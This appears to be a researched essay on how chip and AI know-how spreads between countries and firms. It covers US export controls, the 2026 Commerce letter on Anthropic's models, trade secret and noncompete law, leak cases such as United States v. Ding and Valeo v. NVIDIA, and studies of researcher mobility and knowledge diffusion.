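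4. The exemption for advanced computing removes the license requirement that would otherwise follow.
5. The employer still has to check the other controls, especially 3E002 and, if the chip has gate-all-around transistors, 3E905.

If the engineer then opens the same file on a laptop in Shanghai, the exemption no longer helps, because the technology has actually left the country. A green card wouldn't help either, because it would prevent only the deemed export in California.

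Export controls are hardest to apply to advice given from memory. Suppose a former NVIDIA engineer, a US citizen, answers a foreign chip designer's questions by phone. The engineer can freely explain textbook principles and anything NVIDIA has published. An unpublished method for keeping the chip's multipliers busy may be 3E001 technology, even if the engineer never wrote it down. Sharing that method with a designer in Shenzhen requires a license. A designer's location in Germany generally no longer triggers the requirement by itself, but the engineer can't use a German client to pass the method on to China. Much of what an experienced engineer knows, such as which designs are likely to fail, falls between published information and clearly controlled methods. It is difficult to say whether that kind of judgment is technology required for a given TPP or just the engineer's skill. Even if no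 license is necessary, the engineer may owe NVIDIA a duty under trade secret law.

### What Americans may do for Chinese factories

The advice could also break a rule that depends on who gives it. Since October 12, 2022, BIS has restricted what "US persons" may do to support Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, even if everything they supply is outside the EAR. US persons include citizens and green card holders anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone in the United States. An American technician in Shanghai can therefore need a license to service a Japanese machine, though a Japanese colleague would not need one under this rule.

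The restriction is aimed at factories, so advising a company that only designs chips is less likely to break it than helping SMIC produce them. The 2023 revision excluded published information and fundamental research, and it made an exception for Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* quotes BIS's aim of not "unduly undermining" their ability to work for these companies. The exception does not cover Americans at Chinese-owned chipmakers, who may have to leave their jobs to comply with US law.

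This restriction makes up for a gap in the rules on technology, because BIS may find it hard to prove that an adviser disclosed a particular secret but can more easily find out where an American works. The restriction does not apply to a Taiwanese engineer who leaves TSMC for SMIC.

### Classification and the Atomic Energy Act

Export controls are weaker than government classification. The US government can classify only information that it owns, produced or controls. Even Americans then need a security clearance and a reason to see it. NVIDIA, by contrast, owns its circuit layouts. It can show them to any US citizen and can stop keeping them secret whenever it wants.

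The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further. It restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material from the moment someone creates that information, unless the government has declassified it. People often call such information "born secret". As the government interprets the Act, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home, from public sources and without government money, can't legally publish it.

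The government tested that reading in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the Act could stop a private author from publishing.

No American law treats AI chip designs this way. Congress could try to pass one, but it would be far harder to apply than the nuclear rules. Governments are the only customers for nuclear weapons, while NVIDIA has to share parts of its designs with factories, packagers and programmers in several countries. Much of the industry's progress also comes from open research. A rule that made new methods secret as soon as they were developed would cover American researchers as well as Chinese ones, and officials would have to decide which of thousands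 of papers a year helped people build faster chips.

### Free speech and Bernstein

The Constitution also limits what the government can control. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classified it as a munition, so he needed a license to post the source code online. He sued in 1995, in a case known as *Bernstein v. United States*.

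A federal district court agreed that source code is speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it let officials block speech in advance. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that no court could review their refusals.

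That opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. Before they decided, the government relaxed its rules on publishing encryption code, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

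Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the policy debates after these lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. This is right about private transfers, but Bernstein sued for the right to publish. If BIS required a license for researchers to publish H100 timings or a new circuit design, the requirement would face the objections the 1999 panel raised. An engineer who secretly sells NVIDIA's layouts to a Chinese company would have a much weaker free speech defense.

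### From chips to AI models

Chips are used to train AI models, and the government has also tried to control some models directly. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, or parameters. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used in the main stage of training V3, unless their developers had published the weights.

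BIS treated foreign staff more strictly under 4E091 than under the chip rules. The license requirement was worldwide, and its exemption for deemed exports covered only permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, so a short-term contractor from abroad could have required a license. BIS never enforced 4E091 and removed it in November 2026.

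By then the Commerce Department had used a faster method. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes Fable as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The letter required a license to transfer the models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. It explicitly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

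Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic believed that a way to bypass Fable's safeguards was the immediate cause of the order, which it called disproportionate. Hoefer mentions reports that officials were also worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos, but the reports relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

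The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. Fable 5 stayed under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter was in force for 18 days and no longer restricts what Anthropic's foreign staff may see.

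Commerce used the same kind of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, for NVIDIA's H20. Just Security explains that the department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The Anthropic letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on BIS's power to require a license when an item might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, says Commerce had not previously treated a model as an item under these laws, or access to it as an export.

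The second claim is more doubtful. Harvard Law Review discusses whether an AI company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. For years BIS did not treat the use of ordinary hosted software as an export, as long as the user couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chatbot's user doesn't receive the model's weights or source code. The reply might contain controlled technology, but that would be a reason to control that particular reply. The case for a deemed export is stronger for an Anthropic engineer who can open the weights or source code.

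The government's decision-making is also open to criticism. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. A public rule would have given Anthropic and its users a chance to comment, and officials might have learned in advance that the company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality. A letter is faster, which matters if a model could help a hostile intelligence service within days. According to WilmerHale, BIS gave itself a further "is informed" power in November, this time over advanced chips and related items.

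## Trade secrets when engineers change employers

If an NVIDIA engineer moves to AMD, which is also in Santa Clara, and describes an unreleased chip to American colleagues there, nobody has exported anything. NVIDIA would have to rely on trade secret law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. Most states have similar laws.

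### The legal test

Both federal statutes use the same definition of a trade secret. An owner who sues has to show that:

1. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
2. The information has economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.
3. Someone acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent, and knew or had reason to know that it came from a theft or a breach of confidence.

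Improper means include theft, bribery, spying, lying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one.

To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would suffer. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, also requires a connection to a foreign state. The defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

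The H100's published peak speed fails the first two conditions because it is public. Before launch, the same figure could have been a trade secret, provided NVIDIA shared it only under confidentiality agreements. An unreleased circuit layout meets the conditions for much longer, because it could save a rival years of work and designers normally show it only to the teams that need it. If a company left its layouts in a folder that every contractor could open, a court might find that it hadn't taken reasonable measures, even if the design was valuable.

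Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means under the DTSA, so TechInsights could take apart a Huawei card without misappropriating a trade secret. DeepSeek found the weakness in the H800's FP8 circuits by testing the chip, so its discovery was lawful too, even if NVIDIA regarded the weakness as a secret.

The tester must obtain the chip legitimately, though. A server maker that takes apart a sample it received under a confidentiality agreement has probably broken its contract, and may also have misappropriated a trade secret. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 lets a rival reproduce a chip's layout to study it, but for ten years bars anyone except the designer from making chips from the copy.

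Unlike a trade secret, a patent lets its owner stop even someone who invented the same thing independently. But the patent office publishes the method, and the protection lasts only about 20 years, so chip manufacturers keep many of their process settings secret instead.

### The skill an engineer may keep

Engineers can take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not their former employer's secrets, even memorized ones. A former TSMC engineer who sets up a competitor's machine with the exact gas pressure and timing remembered from a TSMC etching step has used a secret, just like one who brought a printout. The same engineer's sense that a certain flaw on a wafer usually comes from uneven heating counts as general skill.

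Courts decide case by case whether an engineer's knowledge is a trade secret. They consider how specific it is, whether other people in the field have it, and whether the engineer had it before taking the job. Knowledge of failures is especially hard to restrict. An engineer who watched NVIDIA spend six months on a cache design that didn't work won't try it at AMD. Such knowledge can legally be a trade secret, but a court could hardly order the engineer to try the failed design again.

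California courts tend to favor the employee. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), in which Apple successfully defended its hiring of another company's staff. The appeals court held that letting a company sue former employees for using their own knowledge in a new job would in effect impose a noncompete agreement on them after the fact.

### Noncompetes and inevitable disclosure

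A noncompete agreement bars an employee from working for competitors for a set time after leaving. Many American states enforce these agreements if their length and scope are reasonable. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In 2024 it gave employees the right to sue over noncompetes, extended the ban to agreements signed in other states, and required employers to tell staff that their noncompetes were void. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Apple all have their headquarters in California, so their engineers can join a rival immediately after resigning.

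Companies elsewhere have sometimes obtained a similar ban without a contract. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can bar someone from a job so similar to their old one that they couldn't avoid using the former employer's secrets. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal court barred a manager for about five months from working at Quaker, which sold competing drinks, because he knew PepsiCo's marketing plans.

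California rejects this doctrine too. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, the state's appeals court reasoned in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into noncompetes. A former employer there has to prove that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. The DTSA similarly prevents federal judges from barring people from a job merely because of what they know.

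In a later California case, *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Intel had used circuit simulation software that another company had built with source code stolen from Silvaco. The court held that running the finished program was not using the secret code, just as eating a pie is not using its recipe. It also held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation.

A noncompete is easy to enforce because the employer only has to prove where the engineer works. It is also overbroad, because it keeps engineers out of jobs where they might have used only their own skill.

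### Tighter rules in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan allows noncompetes of up to two years if the company pays the former employee at least half the old salary during that time. Its courts can also bar someone from working for a competitor after a noncompete expires. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011, after his noncompete had expired. TSMC sued, and the courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 to protect TSMC's secrets. The final ruling came only four months before that date. Two years later, Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC.

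Taiwan has since turned to criminal law. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act set long prison terms for stealing "national core key technologies" to benefit China or another foreign power. It also covers people who take such technologies for use abroad, even if no government would benefit. The official list includes processes for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. Some people who work on core technologies with government funding need permission to visit China. In 2021, the labor ministry told recruiters to take down advertisements for jobs in China.

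South Korea keeps a list of national core technologies, which includes advanced memory chips. Anyone who illegally sends one abroad faces at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million). Under another law, companies can designate specialists in strategic technologies, sign contracts that restrict their moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for their travel records.

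South Korean courts also enforce noncompetes. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix researcher who had worked on high-bandwidth memory not to work for the American chipmaker Micron, or pay 10 million won a day. The researcher had left SK hynix in July 2022 with a two-year noncompete, so the order covered only its last five months. An engineer can spend most of a noncompete period at a competitor before a court acts, even where the law is strict.

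### Google's chip files: United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He became a US permanent resident in 2021, so showing him controlled chip files in California after that was not a deemed export.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the trial evidence summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors counted more than 500 files at trial. The 2025 indictment had alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's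 *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company and had an intern scan his badge at the office while he was in China.

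Prosecutors alleged in the first indictment, from March 2024, that Ding avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. According to the indictment, Google noticed a new batch of uploads in December 2023 and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one.

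At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found overwhelming evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

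In August Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because of the timing of the evidence and what it showed about Ding's intent. He had earlier ruled that a theft can count as economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored or coordinated it, Courthouse News reported. The charges covered uploads that ended in the spring of 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state, such as his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, came from later that year. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that even this evidence only suggested a wish to make money off the Chinese government. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him as calling it a rare trial in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence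 on one element.

On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the sentence also included two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because of what he called a systematic and brazen theft.

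Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up program MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The department, which didn't have to prove its claim to a jury, said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant trade secret theft. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

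### Valeo v. NVIDIA

NVIDIA has faced such accusations. In 2021 Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a software engineer at a German unit of the French car-parts maker Valeo, moved to NVIDIA. Both companies were working on driver assistance for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo alleged that before leaving, he downloaded tens of thousands of files and 6 GB of source code for its parking and driving systems, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo* (2023).

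Fortune (2023), citing the lawsuit, reported that Valeo found out by accident during a 2022 video call between the companies, when Moniruzzaman shared his screen and left source code visible that his former colleagues recognized as Valeo's. The colleagues took a screenshot of the code before he closed it, according to Yang and Wang.

A German court convicted the engineer, Moniruzzaman, of trade secret offenses. Valeo claimed in its complaint that its code had saved NVIDIA millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of dollars in development costs. NVIDIA denied using the code. According to Outlook Business' *High-Stakes Test for AI & Auto Tech*, NVIDIA said that it had fired Moniruzzaman and removed his contributions, and that Valeo had lost a related case in Germany. But Valeo said investigators had found some of its files on his NVIDIA computer.

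In August 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Valeo had enough circumstantial evidence of a benefit to NVIDIA to take the case to a jury (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Faces Trial Over Engineer’s ‘Stolen’ Code Oops Moment*, 2025). The ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably side with Valeo. The companies settled on undisclosed terms that December, a month before the trial was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data*, 2025). NVIDIA's use of the code therefore remains an allegation, although a court did find the engineer guilty.

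### TSMC's 2-nanometer process

The information in the TSMC case went to a supplier. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. According to the court's account, as reported by WOKV, he used his relationships with former colleagues to obtain secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced, which he photographed and copied. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC.

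TSMC's internal monitoring detected unusual file access in July 2025, Parameter reports. Prosecutors arrested six people, and Tokyo Electron fired an employee and said it was cooperating, according to Fortune (2025).

On April 27, 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under the National Security Act. Taiwan News lists terms of six, three and two years for three other TSMC engineers and a suspended ten-month sentence for a Tokyo Electron employee. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, but suspended the fine for three years. Tokyo Electron said no confidential data had leaked, according to Monica Chen in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. The judgment was open to appeal.

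Chen's sentence is ten times as long as Ding's, although Chen was helping one of TSMC's suppliers and Ding was planning a company in China. Most of the difference comes from the statutes. Taiwan's law bases the charge on which technology someone took, and its list plainly includes the 2-nanometer process. American law reserves its heaviest charge for people who intend to help a foreign government, and that intent is much harder to prove.

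### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said that Li had sold about $7 million of its shares, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device, and resigned within days. It also alleged that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said its security team noticed irregularities in a routine check, according to NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*.

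xAI says Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported. No trial has tested that claim. In September 2025 a judge issued a temporary restraining order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The order did not decide whether he had stolen anything. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden, described his dilemma. If he stayed silent, xAI could ask the civil court to hold it against him, but any answers he gave could help prosecutors.

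xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lured away eight employees to get at xAI's secrets. Several had talked to the same recruiter on the encrypted app Signal, and two, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly taken source code or other files. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI. She let xAI try again.

The restraining order weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer because of the order, so he never started there, and xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his files.

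xAI's second attempt rested on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted to learn how xAI had trained Grok 4 because OpenAI's own next update couldn't compete on complex reasoning. On June 15 Lin dismissed the suit again, this time permanently. She found that asking a recruit to talk about past work is routine.

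xAI had pointed to a slide that Li had marked "confidential". But OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to his promise to keep the recruitment private. Lin also held that a company that merely receives a secret has not acquired it in the legal sense, which takes some action on its part.

This protects an employer when a candidate blurts out confidential information. It also gives an unscrupulous interviewer a reason to ask broad questions and let candidates talk. The company would still be liable if it knowingly used what it heard, but the former employer would have to prove that use. With an AI model, this may be nearly impossible from outside the company because a training method leaves no obvious mark on the finished product, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues. Copying a circuit layout is easier to prove, since an analyst can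 compare the two chips under a microscope.

xAI gave notice of appeal in July, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. A judge refused on September 30 because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not baseless enough, as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reported.

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging the kind of conduct that xAI could not point to. Apple claims that a former engineer used a laptop he had kept to download dozens of Apple files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple employee, told candidates to bring real parts and prototypes to interviews. If Apple can prove these claims, it won't need to show what anyone remembered. OpenAI has said in response that it has no interest in other companies' trade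 secrets.

### Which leaks reach a court

Physical or digital copies were central to all four disputes. Ding's uploads were dated, Valeo had a screenshot, and Chen had photographed TSMC's material. The weakest claim was xAI's second one against OpenAI, which depended on what Li said in a meeting and what his listeners understood. If an engineer copies nothing and explains a design from memory in conversation, the former employer has almost no evidence to present in court.

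A judge can order an engineer to delete a file and have an expert check the laptop, but neither is possible for what the engineer remembers. The court can forbid the engineer to disclose a method, though the former employer will rarely learn of a breach. In California, the former employer can't ask for the safer remedy of keeping the engineer out of the new job.

These cases are therefore a poor guide to how chip knowledge usually leaks. Suppose engineers leak equally often by copying files and by talking, but employers can prove 30 percent of the copying and only 1 percent of the talking. Courts would then see 30 cases of copying for every case of talking, and a reader of court records would conclude that talking hardly mattered. The real percentages are unknown, but court records surely overrepresent copying relative to talking.

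Even copying often goes unnoticed. Google missed Ding's first uploads for a year and a half, and Valeo might never have learned that its code had been copied if Moniruzzaman had closed a window on his computer sooner. A company that finds a leak may prefer to settle quietly, especially with a supplier or customer it needs. Prosecutors also have reasons to choose cases with a link to China and good documentary evidence.

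The number of lawsuits does not measure how often trade secrets leak. Companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect, according to data from the legal data firm Lex Machina in *File First, Pay Later*. Some of those suits accuse companies that took nothing, and a company that can't use a noncompete has a reason to sue just to slow a rival's hiring.

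## How fast technical knowledge spreads between firms, and what slows it

How often researchers change employers, how soon companies learn what their rivals are doing, and how long they then take to match it are better evidence of how fast knowledge spreads than lawsuits are.

Some people in AI think a company can hardly keep a technical secret at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only a few people understand the most valuable methods.
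2. Those people often move to rival companies.
3. They talk, both to new colleagues and to old friends.
4. A short hint can save a rival months of work.

A hint can save a company months of work. Suppose it knows ten possible ways to stop a training run from breaking down, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. A new recruit who knows which one works cuts that to the month needed to confirm it. Even a recruit who can only rule out five cuts the average to three months.

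The hint shortens the search but not the work that follows. If the company needs two more months to build the method into its software, the total time falls from 7.5 months to 3. If it needs three years to equip a factory, the total time falls only from 41.5 months to 37. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI training methods than for chip manufacturing.

### Where researchers go and how long they stay

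The venture capital firm SignalFire measured what share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 at Google DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. If recruits left at a steady rate, Anthropic would have lost about 11 percent of those remaining each year and OpenAI about 18 percent.

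SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Any secrets these engineers carried would mostly have gone to Anthropic.

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct rivals: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two in the summer of 2026.

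In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by an average of 97 percent a year since 2022, and Anthropic's by 152 percent. If 2025 was a typical year, departures equaled about 21 percent of OpenAI's staff at the start of the year and about 7 percent of Anthropic's. These rough estimates fit SignalFire's data fairly well.

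Researchers also move in groups, and several people from one team can reconstruct much more than one person can. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that about 20 former OpenAI employees joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In January 2026 two of the start-up's leaders went to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that another researcher was joining them.

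Not every departure threatens a secret. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind, but DeepMind had already published the method. Zeki's data cover everyone in a research or engineering role, most of whom probably don't know their employer's most valuable methods.

Chip engineers seem to move less. SignalFire (2026) estimates that about 9 percent of engineers leave each year across 12 large technology companies, including NVIDIA. NVIDIA told investors that 2.7 percent of its staff left in its 2024 fiscal year, when its rising share price made leaving expensive. The Pragmatic Engineer ranks NVIDIA last of the ten companies that OpenAI recruits from most, and does not include it among the six listed for Anthropic.

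### What engineers tell their rivals

Engineers have practical reasons to talk to people at competing companies. As von Hippel explained in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), much of the know-how they need is too specialized to be published, and working it out alone can be slow and expensive. Engineers who make similar products elsewhere are the most likely to have the answer. At most of the American steel mills von Hippel studied, engineers routinely gave such help, sometimes to direct competitors, and expected help in return.

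Talk is not necessarily the main way companies learn about each other, though. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. The managers rated ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
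|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Reading publications or attending technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the competitor's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking with the competitor's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Hiring and conversation ranked below independent research on average, across industries as different as milk and guided missiles. But in a group of 43 industries, hiring a competitor's researchers scored 5.1 for new processes, higher than any other method. The managers may also have been reluctant to admit how much they learned from recruits.

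### How soon rivals find out and catch up

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned about their development decisions and new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Competitors have therefore typically heard of a three-year project by its halfway point.

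A firm can know how something works and still be unable to make it. Levin and colleagues also asked managers how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was a year or less in 85 of 129 industries. For a major unpatented process, it was more than a year, or never in time, in 107 of them. In most industries, the managers thought copying a major process would cost more than half as much as the original research.

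Citation lags are another measure of speed. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common lag between one company's scientific work and its citation by another is 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. Researchers can use an idea long before they publish anything that cites it, so these lags overstate how long knowledge takes to spread. The difference between the two figures is more informative, since it suggests that published science spreads faster than industrial technique.

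Even if details leak within a year, companies may still have reason to keep secrets, especially about processes. The managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated secrecy at 3.57 out of 7 for products, compared with 5.41 for getting to market first. They rated secrecy higher for processes, at 4.31, because customers never see the inside of a factory. An AI training method is like a process in this respect, while a chip is a product that anyone can buy and test.

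*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which found much more faith in secrecy than the earlier survey had. Managers said secrecy had effectively protected 51 percent of their product innovations, about the same as a head start and well above the 35 percent for patents. For semiconductors the figure was 60 percent, though only 18 laboratories answered. Because the two surveys used different scales, Cohen and colleagues compared how methods of protection ranked in 33 matching industries. For product innovations, secrecy ranked first or second in 24 of these industries in 1994 and in none in the earlier survey. Cohen and colleagues did not know why, but one executive they interviewed said that one advantage of secrecy is that it is cheap.

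These findings are compatible with Mansfield's, because a secret that lasts a year can still be worth keeping. NVIDIA replaces its best chips every year or two, so keeping a new design secret for a year covers much of the time it leads the market.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

If people carry knowledge between companies, rules that restrict their moves should slow its spread. This is hard to test by comparing states, because California differs from the others in much more than its ban on noncompete agreements. Michigan provided a better test. It had banned noncompetes since 1905, but an antitrust reform repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, as one Michigan lawyer recalled.

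Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had been active in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. They then compared how mobility changed in Michigan and in the other states, which removes any trend common to both. They also adjusted for the troubles of Michigan's car industry.

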